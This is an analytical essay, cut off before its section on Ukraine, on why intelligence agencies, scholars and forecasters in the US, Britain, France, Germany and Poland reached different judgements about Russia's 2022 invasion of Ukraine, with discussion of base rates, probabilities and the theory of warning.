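# Why Analysts and Forecasters Misjudged the 2022 Invasion of Ukraine

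## The build-up, the warnings and the invasion

On 24 February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the largest in Europe since the Second World War. The two countries had been in conflict since 2014, when Russia annexed the Ukrainian peninsula of Crimea and backed separatists who took control of part of Donbas, Ukraine's industrial east. The separatists declared two "people's republics" there, in Donetsk and Luhansk. A peace plan negotiated in Minsk in 2015 reduced the fighting but did not end it.

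Russian troops and equipment gathered near Ukraine's border for much of the year before the 2022 invasion, in view of commercial satellites. From the autumn of 2021, American officials warned of an invasion, first in private and then in public. Governments, intelligence services, scholars and amateur forecasters had months to say what they expected, and they disagreed widely. Many of their answers survive with dates attached, so we can check who expected what, and when. People who forecast advances in artificial intelligence must also judge whether something well outside the recent trend is about to happen.

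### From the first alert to the attack

The US military raised the first alarm on 31 March 2021, with an alert over a "potential imminent crisis", according to *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (Hinnant, Chernov and colleagues, 2022), an Associated Press account from the third day of the war. Russia was holding drills near the border and had about 100,000 land and naval troops around Ukraine. In April the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, ordered the troops back to their bases, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, tweeted that the redeployment "proportionally reduces tension".

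The withdrawal was only partial. Units left heavy weapons in Crimea and in the Voronezh region, which borders Ukraine. Current and former American intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that some troops had stayed too, and that this would make a later mobilisation quicker. At the time, the crisis seemed to be over. US President Joe Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva in June, and many people saw the summit as Putin's reward for suspending the drills.

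In July Putin published an essay calling Russians and Ukrainians one people. In September Russia held Zapad-2021, a large military exercise that included Belarus, Ukraine's northern neighbour. Some of the participating units did not go home afterwards. Hinnant and colleagues report that by October White House officials believed an enormous crisis was beginning. By early November 90,000 Russian troops were again near the border.

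Biden then sent William Burns, the director of the CIA and a former ambassador to Russia, to Moscow. A CIA director's travels are normally secret, but the White House wanted this trip known. John Sullivan, the US ambassador, who flew with Burns, summed up the message for the New Statesman: "We know you're planning to invade Ukraine. Don't do it." Burns spoke to Putin, who was in Sochi, and to Putin's senior advisers in Moscow. Burns (2023) recalled in *A World Transformed and the Role of Intelligence* that he found them "unmoved" by how much the Americans knew.

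Sullivan recalled that Putin and his officials replied with a mixture of denial and arrogance, while Burns recalled that Putin "made no effort to deny the planning", as quoted in Russia Matters' *William Burns*. Burns told Biden that Putin was leaning hard towards an invasion but had not yet made an irreversible decision.

In early December American officials gave reporters an intelligence document that showed at least 70,000 Russian troops near Ukraine's border and described plans for an attack with up to 175,000. Ukrainian officials estimated that more than 90,000 were already there. Biden and Putin spoke on 7 December, and on 15 December Putin set out his demands. He wanted NATO to rule out membership for Ukraine and other former Soviet states, stop placing weapons in those countries, and pull its forces back from Eastern Europe.

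Russian officials continued to deny any plan to attack, and on 10 January 2022 a deputy foreign minister said there were "no plans, intentions or reasons" to do so. Two days later the United States and NATO rejected Russia's main demands, and they sent written replies at the end of the month. In between, hackers took down Ukrainian government websites and left a message telling readers to "be afraid and expect worse". By 20 January Biden had said publicly that he believed Russia planned to invade. His officials had also begun to publicise plots that they said Putin was considering as pretexts.

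By early February about 150,000 Russian troops were stationed around Ukraine, including a force in Belarus within reach of Kyiv. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, flew to Moscow and then to Kyiv, and said Putin had assured him that Russia would not escalate. American officials had mentioned Wednesday 16 February as a possible date for the attack. Russia's ambassador to the European Union, Vladimir Chizhov, ridiculed the prediction by saying that "wars in Europe rarely start on a Wednesday", and the day passed without an attack.

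The next day US Secretary of State Antony Blinken publicly described the sequence of events the American government expected: a staged provocation, a theatrical meeting of the Russian leadership, a proclamation that Russia must defend ethnic Russians in Ukraine, and then an attack with Kyiv as a main target. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, from the London defence institute RUSI, records that Biden told reporters soon afterwards he was "convinced" Putin had decided on war. In the same days the separatist leaders released videos announcing a general evacuation of women and children. According to the files' metadata, they had recorded the videos days earlier.

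On 21 February Russian state television showed a meeting of Putin's security council, the body of his most senior ministers and intelligence chiefs. According to the Kremlin's transcript, *Security Council meeting* (2022), Putin opened by saying they had met "to discuss the current developments in Donbass". The formal question was whether to recognise the two separatist republics as independent states, as the Russian parliament had asked him to do six days earlier. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov reported small signs of progress in the talks with Washington, recommended continuing them, and said he was due to meet Blinken in Geneva on 24 February.

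Putin had his officials state their views one by one, and they all supported recognizing Donetsk and Luhansk as independent. He announced the recognition late that evening. Russian troops had entered both regions by two in the morning, according to JAMnews' *Putin recognizes independence of Donetsk and Luhansk, Russian troops enter Eastern Ukraine*. Blinken called off the Geneva meeting.

At six in the morning Moscow time on Thursday 24 February, when it was still Wednesday in Washington, Putin announced a "special military operation". He still presented it as a response to the situation in Donbas, though Interfax's *Putin announces special military operation over situation in Donbas* also quotes him promising "the demilitarization and denazification of Ukraine", meaning the whole country. By then, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Announces War Aims Against Ukraine*, Russian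 ground, naval and air forces were moving to attack from several directions. They fired more than 100 missiles in the first hours, mainly at barracks, ammunition stores and airfields, and ground forces crossed from Belarus towards Kyiv. At 06:59 Zelenskyy's office posted *Russia has launched a new military operation against our state* (2022), which reported strikes on military sites and announced that martial law would follow.

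### Whether Russia would invade, and how the war would go

People who talked about "predicting the war" often meant different things. Some meant whether Russia would invade. Others meant how the war would go if it did, including how fast Russian forces would advance, whether Kyiv would fall, and how hard Ukrainians would fight. A person can answer one of these questions well and the other badly. *The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS, is about the second question, so its subtitle does not refer to predictions of whether Russia would invade.

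Putin's decision to invade depended on how he expected the war to go, which could differ from what the two armies were able to do. A forecaster who was sure that an invasion would go badly therefore still had to ask whether Putin thought so too. It is easy to confuse forecasting the fighting with forecasting the decision, because a leader who expects to win in days has more reason to attack than one who expects a long and ruinous fight.

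"Invade" could also mean two different things. A limited incursion would have sent Russian troops into Donbas, perhaps openly into the territory that the separatists already held, perhaps some way beyond it. A full-scale invasion meant an attack from several directions aimed at Kyiv and the government. Russia began the first on the night of 21 February and the second on the 24th. A January forecast that Putin would move into Donbas and stop there would have seemed right on 22 February, until the full-scale invasion two days later proved it wrong.

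Some analysts expected far more than an incursion into Donbas but well short of an attempt to replace the government. In late January, *Parsing the Evidence*, published by the Harvard-based project Russia Matters, sorted several analysts by whether they thought a large-scale invasion was likely. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute was among those who did. He thought the most likely operation would stay mostly east of the Dnieper, the river that divides the country, and keep out of the cities. It might take land around Kyiv to force concessions, and it might end with a planned withdrawal after as little as a week or two.

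### Capability, intent, base rates and probabilities

Intelligence analysts distinguish capability, what an actor is able to do, from intent, what it has decided or wishes to do. Russia's capability was easier to judge. Anyone with satellite pictures could count tanks and field hospitals, even if the counts differed, as the American and Ukrainian figures did in December. Analysts had to judge intent from secret sources, from what Russian leaders said, or by inference. In mid-November, a senior European diplomat told the Associated Press that their government could see the build-up, but "we don't see that there is intention on Putin's part so far".

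Intent also comes in degrees. A leader may want something for years, order plans for it, and move troops to have the option, but decide only at the end. Burns's report from Moscow in November described Putin as somewhere in this process. If a leader has not yet decided, even the best-placed spy cannot discover his decision, and analysts can only judge which way he is leaning.

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable past cases, and it gives a forecaster a starting point before looking at the details of a new case. Simon Saradzhyan, one of the analysts in the Russia Matters survey, examined seven occasions on which Putin probably had to decide whether to send troops abroad, and found that he had done so in three, which gives a base rate of about 43%. Saradzhyan was looking for the conditions behind those decisions and did not offer the count as a forecast.

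The base rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. Samuel Charap, Edward Geist and others at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied a much longer list, 25 Russian interventions since 1991. Their list can show what the interventions had in common, but it cannot supply a base rate because it leaves out the times when Russia held back. The kind of event matters just as much. How often Russia sent troops anywhere abroad does not show how likely it was to attack the capital of a large neighbour, and there were very few past cases of such an attack to count.

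Forecasters who give an event a 40% chance mean that about 40 in every 100 events given that number should happen. So one outcome cannot prove a 40% forecast wrong, although if the event happens, an 80% forecast was closer. Numbers are harder to reinterpret later than words. Russia Matters summed up the White House's answer in late January as "a qualified yes" and the Kremlin's as "a qualified no", and two readers could reasonably attach quite different odds to either phrase.

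A probability forecast is hard to interpret unless the question is exact. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) opened on 10 December 2021 on a public forecasting platform, a website that collects and combines many people's probability forecasts. It defined an invasion as at least 50,000 Russian troops, under Russian insignia, entering Ukrainian territory, including the separatist-held parts of Donbas but not Crimea. An invasion that Ukraine repelled would still count, so how the war would go had no bearing on the result. But the definition did not separate a full-scale invasion from a large, open deployment into Donbas, since either would have made the answer yes. The question drew 174 participants, and their last combined forecast before it closed was 89%. That figure dates from February, so it does not show what the group thought when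 the question opened in December.

The probability of a full-scale invasion equals the probability of any invasion multiplied by the probability that an invasion, if it came, would be full-scale. For example, a forecaster in January might have given some kind of attack a probability of 60%, and thought there was a 25% chance that such an attack would be aimed at Kyiv. That forecaster would have considered an invasion more likely than not, but given the full-scale invasion that began on 24 February a probability of 15%.

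### Who was forecasting, and with what information

Six groups left enough of a record to examine, and they did not all have the same information.

- American and British intelligence agencies had secret sources on Russian planning as well as the satellite pictures.
- The French and German governments had their own intelligence services, briefings from the Americans, and direct talks with Putin.
- The Ukrainian government had the American warnings, its own intelligence, and almost eight years' experience of fighting Russian-backed forces in Donbas.
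- Scholars and commentators worked from public material: speeches, satellite photographs, the record of earlier Russian interventions, and estimates of what a war and sanctions would cost.
- Users of forecasting platforms and traders on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, had mostly the same public material and could also see one another's estimates.
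- Military analysts, inside government and out, had counts of troops and weapons on both sides and the example of Russia's campaigns in Georgia, Crimea and Syria. Their forecasts matter most for the question of how the war would go.

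## The view that Russia would invade, held by American and British intelligence

By October 2021 American intelligence officials thought Russia was probably preparing what they called a "significant strategic attack" on Ukraine, meaning a full-scale invasion. They believed the Russians expected to take Kyiv within 72 hours. British officials were reaching a similar view by the end of the year. Neither group claimed that Putin had decided to invade until the week before the attack.

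The American and British agencies had good evidence of a Russian plan to invade, but they had to infer whether Putin, the only person who could approve it, would do so.

### The evidence of preparation

Troop deployments were the easiest part of Russia's preparations to observe. The Intercept reported that Russia "did little to conceal" them, and commercial satellites let outsiders follow them in some detail. CSIS's *Russia's Gamble in Ukraine* found that the Russian military had built at least eight new compounds between early November 2021 and late January 2022 at Yelnya, a town in western Russia where a motorised rifle division has its headquarters. The number of vehicles, trailers and structures had grown by 45% at one compound, and the number of tanks, howitzers and other weapons had grown by about a quarter at two others.

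Counts like these show what an army could do. Seth Jones presented them to reporters in late January at CSIS's *Press Briefing* and said at the outset that none of it meant the Russians would "definitively invade". He listed six things Russia might do with the force, all consistent with the same photographs. They ranged from holding back and relying on cyberattacks and proxies to seizing the whole country.

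Other preparations were harder to explain as a bluff. An army gathered to frighten a neighbour needs visible tanks, but it has less use for supplies that matter only once fighting starts. American officials watched medical supplies, including blood, move towards the border. Blood keeps for only a few weeks, so an army has little reason to bring it forward unless it expects casualties soon. British officials noticed that units remaining after the Zapad exercise had kept large stocks of ammunition. Strategists call such acts costly signals, meaning acts that would be expensive or pointless for someone only bluffing.

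Secret intelligence revealed more. American officials later said they had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and obtained "extraordinary detail" on its plans. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and its foreign intelligence service, MI6, also contributed. A February 2026 reconstruction, drawn from more than 100 interviews and reprinted by the Taipei Times, describes some of the intelligence, including intercepted communications that made little sense unless an attack was coming. It also describes signs of planning for operations west of the Dnieper, which a war over Donbas, well to the east of the river, would not require.

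In *Putin's Wager in Russia's Standoff with the West*, the military analyst Michael Kofman (2022) wrote that the Russian military had also been building up a sizeable reserve and testing it with partial call-ups. He explained that this mattered because a ground invasion would leave Russia holding Ukrainian territory for some time, if only to protect supply lines, which would require follow-on forces and perhaps reserves.

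In January 2022 the agencies obtained more specific intelligence. They learned of plans to seize Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv, which Russia could use to fly in troops and take the city. They also learned of lists of Ukrainians whom the Russians meant to intern. Russia would have a use for such lists only if it expected to be in charge after the invasion.

An example with invented numbers shows how much stronger the second kind of evidence is. Suppose an analyst initially considers an attack and a bluff equally likely. She assumes that an attacking Russia would certainly mass its troops and that a bluffing Russia would do so 80% of the time. Seeing the troops then raises her probability of an attack only from 50% to about 56%. If she also assumes that an attacking Russia would draw up internment lists 50% of the time and a bluffing Russia 10% of the time, learning of the lists raises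 her probability further, to about 86%.

The "one time in ten" is the weak point in that calculation, because general staffs write plans they never use, and a thorough planner might draw up lists for a war the leadership did not intend to start. But a bluff works only if the other side sees it, and Russia was trying to hide the lists and the Hostomel plan. Unless Moscow was deliberately feeding the Americans false documents, these plans could not have been part of a show of force.

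Much of the detail comes from officials describing a success after the event, and outsiders cannot check the intercepts. But evidence from before the invasion supports the core of the claim. A document that American officials gave reporters in early December described a large offensive, and by late January both governments had said publicly that Moscow was preparing to replace the government in Kyiv.

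### Reasoning without proof of a decision

Nobody had evidence that Putin had decided to invade. After Burns's trip to Moscow, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the Russian government was giving "serious consideration and operational planning" to an invasion but that Putin had not yet decided. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which shared the American alarm, judged in its annual report that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February, and that "only a political decision" would then be required.

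This gap is normal. Cynthia Grabo, an American analyst who wrote a standard work on warning intelligence, pointed out that once troops are in position, the order to attack can come just a few hours ahead. Douglas Nicoll, a British intelligence official who reviewed strategic warning in the 1980s, found that a state may plan and train for up to a year but complete its final preparations and deployment quite quickly. An agency that waits for proof of the decision may therefore have almost no time to warn anyone. American analysts expected Putin to decide at the last minute, and the invasion surprised members of his own government and armed forces.

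The analysts stopped asking for proof that Putin would attack and asked, "Why wouldn't he?" To answer that, they needed to know how the war looked to him, and they already believed that the Russians expected Kyiv to fall in three days. Burns, in a recording broadcast by KPBS (2022), said Putin was "apparently convinced that his window was closing for shaping Ukraine's orientation". In a later account, excerpted by Johnson's Russia List, Burns added that Putin and his advisers saw the coming winter as a favourable opportunity and were badly overestimating their own position. Putin therefore had few reasons, as he saw it, to hold back, even if he was wrong about the war.

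Relying on the question "Why wouldn't he?" is risky without other evidence, because analysts have to assume they know what might stop the other side. Asking it about every army massed on a border would raise many false alarms, and could have raised one during the build-up of spring 2021. The question was reasonable by the winter because the agencies had evidence of Russian plans for the capital and preparations for holding territory, and because the CIA director had warned Putin of the consequences and seen no sign that they troubled him.

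The agencies were less accurate about the date. Officials thought an attack on 20 January likely, then mentioned 16 February, and some sources expected it before the Winter Olympics closed on 20 February. Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, came closest. According to Russia Matters, she suggested on 26 January that Putin might wait until the second half of February to avoid annoying Xi Jinping by spoiling the Beijing games. There may have been no fixed date, but each predicted date that passed without an attack made the next warning harder to believe.

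### How the warning reached allies and the public

In November 2021 Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed the heads of NATO's intelligence services. She later recalled Biden's instruction to share intelligence with the allies and get them to see an invasion as "a plausible possibility", so that joint planning could start. Hinnant and colleagues report that American officials first shared specifics with Zelenskyy and European governments at this time, and eventually shared them with the public. According to Babel, a Ukrainian news outlet, Burns personally warned Zelenskyy in mid-January that Russia would invade within weeks. Most of the allies and the Ukrainian government remained unconvinced.

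To share this material, the Americans had to downgrade it by removing whatever might reveal a source. As early as October, Biden reportedly responded to the assessments by saying "we can dumb this down and make it unclassified". Commercial satellite pictures helped because officials could point to a photograph that anyone could buy and say what they thought it meant, without mentioning the intercept that had persuaded them. Jim Hockenhull, then Britain's chief of defence intelligence, later described open sources as a kind of screen onto which officials could project their assessments.

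The disclosures became more specific over the winter. In January Blinken said that Russian intelligence services were recruiting current and former Ukrainian officials to take over the government, and the British foreign secretary, Liz Truss, issued a similar statement. The two governments also exposed Russian plans to stage "false flag" attacks and blame them on Ukraine. When Moscow announced in February that some troops were leaving, Hockenhull publicly contradicted it. The British defence ministry also tweeted the likely routes of the attack, which proved correct.

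The White House prepared for an invasion while it warned of one. NDU Press (2025), reviewing a chapter by the official Alexander Bick, links this preparation to the withdrawal from Kabul in summer 2021, when poor planning had embarrassed the administration. The National Security Council's staff did not want a repeat and proposed a "tiger team" to work full time on how likely an invasion was and what the United States should do about it, which Jake Sullivan approved. Bick led the team, according to the Wilson Center's *Dr. Alexander Bick*. It worked through scenarios ranging from a limited show of force to a full-scale invasion with mass casualties. Before the attack, Nakashima and Parker reported in the Washington Post that the team had run two exercises of several hours each, one with cabinet members, and had written a playbook for the first two weeks of a war.

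The disclosures are hard to judge as forecasts because they were also meant to influence events. Officials wanted to persuade allies, undermine Russia's pretexts and, if possible, make Putin hesitate. But if the publicity had led him to call off the invasion, the warnings would have looked like false alarms. In January, some outsiders also suspected that Washington was exaggerating to put pressure on Moscow or Kyiv, and the earlier claims about Iraqi weapons had given them reason to.

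Publicizing the intelligence did not stop the invasion. It persuaded people largely because the predictions came true, so doing the same with weaker evidence is risky. An American official later said of disclosures during the war that "it doesn't have to be solid intelligence when we talk about it". After a few wrong predictions made on that basis, the agencies would lose the credibility they had earned in February 2022.

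### Whether the warning was a success

Burns said in remarks published by Russia Matters as *William Burns at George W. Bush Presidential Center* that the CIA provided "accurate early warning of the invasion that was coming". Scholars of intelligence expect more from a warning than accuracy. Grabo writes that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that he has been warned.

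John Gentry and Joseph Gordon define a successful warning as one in which the agency collects enough information for a sound judgement, assesses it, and communicates it persuasively and early enough for leaders to decide whether to respond. By their definition, a warning can succeed even if leaders decide to do nothing. Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott also require the warning to be clear enough to prompt a response and to leave time for one. Erik Dahl, who compared attacks that intelligence had stopped with attacks it had missed, requires both a receptive policymaker and precise intelligence, since most of what agencies hold before a surprise attack is too general to act on.

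The warning met all of these tests in Washington and London. It came about four months before the invasion, it described the kind of attack and eventually identified the airport, and the leaders who received it believed it and acted. It strengthened the case in London for sending Ukraine NLAWs, light anti-tank missiles that proved important in the first weeks of the war, and the case in Washington for American arms deliveries. Burns said allied leaders had told him that the credibility of American intelligence helped hold the alliance together once the war began.

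Whether the warning succeeded in Kyiv depends on the definition of success. It met Grabo's condition, since Zelenskyy certainly knew that he had been warned, but not Dahl's, since Zelenskyy, its most important recipient, was not receptive and did not believe it. Blaming the agencies for this seems harsh, given how much they shared and how often they repeated it. But they could not show Kyiv their best sources, and asking for trust was a poor substitute for that evidence.

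The agencies did not foresee how the war itself would go, but none of these definitions takes that into account. CSIS wrote that "the attack was foreseen, but the immediate outcomes were astonishing."

### Analysts who reached the same view from open sources

Some people without access to classified intelligence reached the same conclusion and published their reasons before the invasion. Kimmage and Kofman (2021) were among the first. In *Russia Won't Let Ukraine Go Without a Fight*, published in Foreign Affairs on 22 November, they wrote that Russia might attack as early as that winter. They acknowledged that Putin could be using the threat of force to extract concessions, as he had before, but warned that this time Moscow "may not be bluffing".

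By 24 January Kofman was willing to go much further, and began an article with "A large war in Europe is likely in the coming weeks." He first pointed to the oddness of Russian diplomacy. Moscow was demanding legally binding guarantees that no US Congress would ratify, though Putin had said he did not trust American assurances. It published its demands, whereas serious negotiators usually work in private. It also refused to split them into parts that might allow a compromise, and insisted on urgent answers. Russia's foreign ministry seemed surprised that it was supposed to draft the treaties. Kofman also asked why Putin, if he wanted to limit Western military cooperation with Ukraine, had not raised the issue at the June summit with Biden and had allowed only a few months for results.

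He then looked at Russia's forces near Ukraine, which had, or would soon have, 65 to 70 battalion tactical groups. Each was a combined unit of about 800 soldiers with its own artillery and air defence. Much of the equipment was parked in the field and could stay there for months while the soldiers waited elsewhere, ready to join it within days. So everyone could see the build-up, but they couldn't tell from it when Russia would act or what it aimed to do. Because troops were arriving in Belarus, he thought a large operation in the coming weeks was probable.

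Kofman's argument was most useful on the scale of an attack. He expected Russia to attack from several directions, encircle Kyiv and seek regime change, while many people thought that if it attacked at all, it would take the rest of Donbas and stop. Russia had already used force to make Ukraine sign the two Minsk accords, and Ukraine had still moved towards the West. Kofman argued that a third agreement would be no easier to enforce, and that air strikes alone would change even less. Only a new government in Kyiv or a partition of the country, backed by Russian troops there, could give Moscow lasting control. He could expect such an invasion without thinking it wise, because Russian leaders, he wrote, might believe that many Ukrainians would welcome them, and might badly misjudge how much the war would harm Russia.

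He was not certain either. Within a day he tweeted that he debated parts of the article with himself daily and hoped he was wrong.

Dmitri Alperovitch was more confident. He was born in Moscow, co-founded the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike and now chairs a think tank. In a Twitter thread in December 2021, he wrote that the Kremlin had already decided to invade later that winter. The Week's *How should the U.S. respond to the coming Russian invasion of Ukraine?* summarises his evidence as the troops, a rise in cyber intrusions, and public ultimatums that Putin would find very hard to withdraw. At that stage he put the probability of an invasion at about 70%.

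In January he told The Record, in *Why this threat intelligence expert believes cyberattacks aren't Ukraine's biggest concern*, that it had reached 95%. He said that diplomacy had collapsed, that Russia was moving staff out of its Kyiv embassy, and that it had sent forces to Belarus, which he called "a major sign that I was looking for". When asked whether all this might be mind games, he answered much as Kofman had, saying that a bluffing Russia would keep negotiating and ask for something it could realistically get.

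In January he gave a 95% chance of an invasion "in the next two to three weeks", a period that ended before 24 February whichever day in January he made the forecast. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. His forecast scores 0.0025, which is nearly perfect, if it is read as saying that Russia would invade at some point that winter, but about 0.90, which is nearly as bad as possible, if it is held to those three weeks. He was right about the more important question, whether Russia would invade, but too sure about when, much like the American officials who gave dates.

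In *Moscow's Compellence Strategy*, published on 18 January, Rob Lee (2022) reached the same conclusion by looking at how Russia's position was changing. He argued that Moscow now regarded Ukraine as permanently hostile and better armed each year, and that the Russian build-up in spring 2021 had failed to deter this. Fighting would therefore seem easier now than later, and small operations would not solve the main problem. He also noted that keeping so many units in the field is expensive, which would push Putin to use them or send them home within months.

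Not everything that the outside analysts read was independent of the intelligence agencies. By January the American and British governments had been publishing their findings for weeks, and Kofman remarked that his regime-change scenario matched claims that Britain had just released. But the arguments that Russia's demands were unattainable and that a small war would be useless did not depend on those findings. A careful reader of public material could conclude that a large invasion was likely, though other careful readers did not. The size of the attack was harder to work out. The agencies knew about the planned attack on Hostomel, while Lee and Alperovitch both expected Russian forces to stay mostly east of the Dnieper.

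## The view that Russia was bluffing, held in Paris, Berlin and Kyiv

Most officials who doubted the American and British warnings did not dispute the troop counts. Étienne de Poncins, then France's ambassador to Ukraine, later said that both sides had seen the same evidence of Russian deployments but disagreed over "what was in Putin's head". Intelligence agencies in Paris and Berlin thought the build-up was a bluff to pressure Ukraine, and so did Ukraine's political leaders. They came to accept that Russia might attack in Donbas, but not that it would launch a full-scale invasion.

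### The case for a bluff

The doubters' best argument was that the Russian force looked too small. A Western intelligence service had obtained Russian estimates that only 10% of Ukrainians would fight and that the rest would support or grudgingly accept a takeover. According to the 2026 reconstruction in the Taipei Times, European analysts thought this hopelessly optimistic, but they also thought the plan looked bad even if the estimates were right. Ten per cent of Ukraine's population was about 4 million people. American officials had spoken of up to 175,000 Russian troops, or about one for every 23 Ukrainians who would fight.

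The troops who would have to take Kyiv from the north looked especially weak. Piotr Krawczyk, then head of Poland's foreign intelligence agency, recalled that the units in Belarus were mostly new recruits who lacked ammunition, fuel, leadership and training. They looked like a decoy to draw Ukrainian forces away from a limited incursion in Donbas.

Russia also had methods short of a full-scale invasion that had worked before. In 2014 it took Crimea with masked soldiers in unmarked uniforms, then fought in Donbas largely through proxies. In spring 2021 it massed troops, and Biden offered Putin a summit, which gave Putin good reason to try another build-up. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College study of intelligence sharing, quotes the Ukrainian defence ministry as saying in November 2021 that Russia was again massing units to maintain tension and put "political pressure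 on neighboring countries".

Zelenskyy also feared that talk of a big war would cause a panic and wreck the economy, and that the country might then collapse without an invasion. He suspected that this was Putin's plan. If so, every public warning from Washington helped Moscow. The theory was plausible but very hard to disprove, because more troops, more cyberattacks and harsher ultimatums would all have made sense as ways of frightening Ukraine.

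The doubters could also point to the CIA. The Intercept reported that in December and January the agency was still writing in classified reports that Putin had not committed to an attack.

Many Ukrainian experts agreed with at least part of this case. On 24 January a group of Ukrainian military specialists called a full-scale invasion "an adventure with no chance of success", according to The Moscow Times' *The World Missed the Warning of 2014 Ukraine Invasion*. Minakov, writing for the Kennan Institute in Washington, put the question to three Ukrainians that month. Borys Kormych, a law professor in Odesa, thought the build-up looked more like brinkmanship than preparation for an invasion, though he said the risk would be highest at the end of February. The journalist Nataliya Gumenyuk called the threat "not a bluff", but could not see how Russia would hold the territory. Victor Andrusiv,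 who ran a school of public administration in Kyiv, considered war inevitable because Russia's demands had left it no way to retreat.

The doubters were right that Ukrainians would resist and that the Russian force was too small. But their conclusion that Putin would not invade depended on him seeing these problems too.

### Doubts that reinforced one another

Haines briefed NATO's intelligence chiefs and, in mid-November, the ambassadors of its 30 members. Jones writes that French and German officials questioned why Russia would intervene and said it would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had in place. Others thought the build-up was an exercise or an attempt to intimidate, or feared that a strong NATO response would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. The ambassadors from Britain, Canada and the three Baltic states accepted what Haines told them.

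An American official later sorted the allies into three camps, according to extracts from a Washington Post investigation posted on Seenthis. Many Western Europeans thought Russia was engaged only in coercive diplomacy. Many of NATO's newer members in the east and south-east expected a limited operation, as in 2014. Britain and the Baltic states expected a full-scale invasion.

The sceptics in Brussels also pointed out that even Ukraine had doubts, but Zelenskyy was hearing the same doubts from them. A senior Ukrainian official recalled that while the British and Americans were predicting war, the French and Germans were telling the president, "Don't listen to this, it's all nonsense." In November Zelenskyy had sent a senior security official to a European capital to say that the war scare was fake. Each side could therefore cite the other's doubts as independent support for its own view,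 even though those doubts partly repeated what it had said itself.

### France

France's military intelligence service, the DRM, had followed the build-up closely since the Zapad exercise. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that DRM analysts were unsure when and how an attack might come, and thought that if Russia did attack, it would wait for better weather. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of France's armed forces, told Le Monde in early March 2022 that the Americans had been right. He said the French services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that the Russians had other options.

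Burkhard's account shows that the French inferred Russia's intent from what it would likely lose by invading. Gustafson and colleagues call this mirror-imaging, which means assuming that another actor sees and weighs things as the analyst does. They add that intelligence from allies persuaded the DRM that Russia would invade on the evening before the attack. The news does not seem to have reached de Poncins in Kyiv, who learned of the invasion when Russian missiles woke him.

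At the end of March, French media reported that the DRM's head, General Eric Vidaud, was losing his job after seven months. Overt Defense's *French Military Intelligence Chief Reportedly Resigns Over Failure To Predict Russian Invasion* (2022) relays the main account, from the newspaper L'Opinion, that an internal defence ministry investigation had faulted his "inadequate briefings". According to The Independent's *France’s military spy chief ‘forced out after failing to predict Ukraine war’*, L'Opinion also said Vidaud was told to leave by the summer and chose to go at once. Euronews (2022) mentions a rival report that his departure was part of a reorganisation.

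Vidaud certainly left, since Gustafson and colleagues name his successor, but the explanations for his departure all come from unnamed sources, and Burkhard's spokesman declined to comment. In a BBC report that RTC 89FM carried, one military source defended Vidaud, saying that his job was to supply intelligence "on operations, not on premeditation" and that he had been right that Russia had the means to invade. This is a fair point about how France divided the work, but it does not fit well with the DRM's prediction about the weather, which was a judgement about what Russia would choose to do.

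### Germany

It is harder to establish what Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, believed, because its head, Bruno Kahl, gave differing accounts. In late January 2022 he said that Russia was prepared to attack but had not yet decided to, and that "thousands" of scenarios remained open. According to *Caught off guard?* (Michaels, 2024), the BND told the German parliament's defence committee on 16 February that Russia was militarily ready to attack at any time, but that the order had not been given. Kahl later claimed that his service had been confident of a large-scale invasion two weeks before it happened. Yet Gustafson and colleagues cite a report that he told Burns immediately before the invasion that it was not going to happen.

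Kahl landed in Kyiv late on 23 February for talks. By then the American, British and Polish agencies had determined that Russia had issued its attack orders. Soon after he reached his hotel, the German government ordered its remaining diplomats to leave by road that night. According to the Taipei Times, Kahl declined to join their convoy because he had important meetings the next day, and Polish intelligence had to help him leave along roads full of fleeing Ukrainians. He later said that he had known the dangers and had gone at the Ukrainian government's request.

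The spy chief turned down the convoy to attend meetings the next morning. It is hard to see why he would have done so if he expected the attack before they began, so his decision is better evidence of what he believed than his later statements. His visit alone reveals less, because a spy chief might knowingly travel to a city that could soon be attacked.

In 2023 Kahl said that the Americans and British had been "a little more courageous" in their assessments and had got the timing wrong before. He had also told a parliamentary hearing that the BND had warned for years that Putin would use force, and that people had dismissed the warnings as fearmongering. The vice chancellor, Robert Habeck, blamed the BND for warning late and misjudging Moscow's intentions at first. A general warning that Putin is willing to use force is much less useful than one that he is about to attack Kyiv, and Michaels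 could not tell from the hearing which kind Kahl meant.

German officials could have found such warnings outside the intelligence services. Michaels reviewed work that selected researchers at German think tanks and universities published between 1 November and 23 February, and found a steady flow of timely and accurate warnings. Researchers whom policymakers had consulted told her the government had shown little interest in discussing a large-scale attack.

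### Poland

Poland's error is the most surprising of the four, because Polish governments had long been more suspicious of Russia than French or German ones, and Poland's intelligence service had good sources in Belarus. Krawczyk says his agency erred because it assumed Russia's spies would tell Putin that Ukrainians would not greet his troops "with flowers and freshly baked cakes".

The Polish analysts' detailed knowledge of the units in Belarus misled them. A competent commander would not send such troops to seize a capital, so the analysts concluded that the troops were there for something else. They did not consider seriously enough that Russia might have a bad plan.

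The Polish government changed its mind in the last two weeks before the invasion, partly because of new intelligence about the same troops. Public accounts do not give the details. On the evening of 23 February, it sent its ambassador in Kyiv, Bartosz Cichocki, a one-paragraph telegram saying that the invasion would start that night. He went outside and saw people checking the playbill of the theatre across the street.

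### Ukraine

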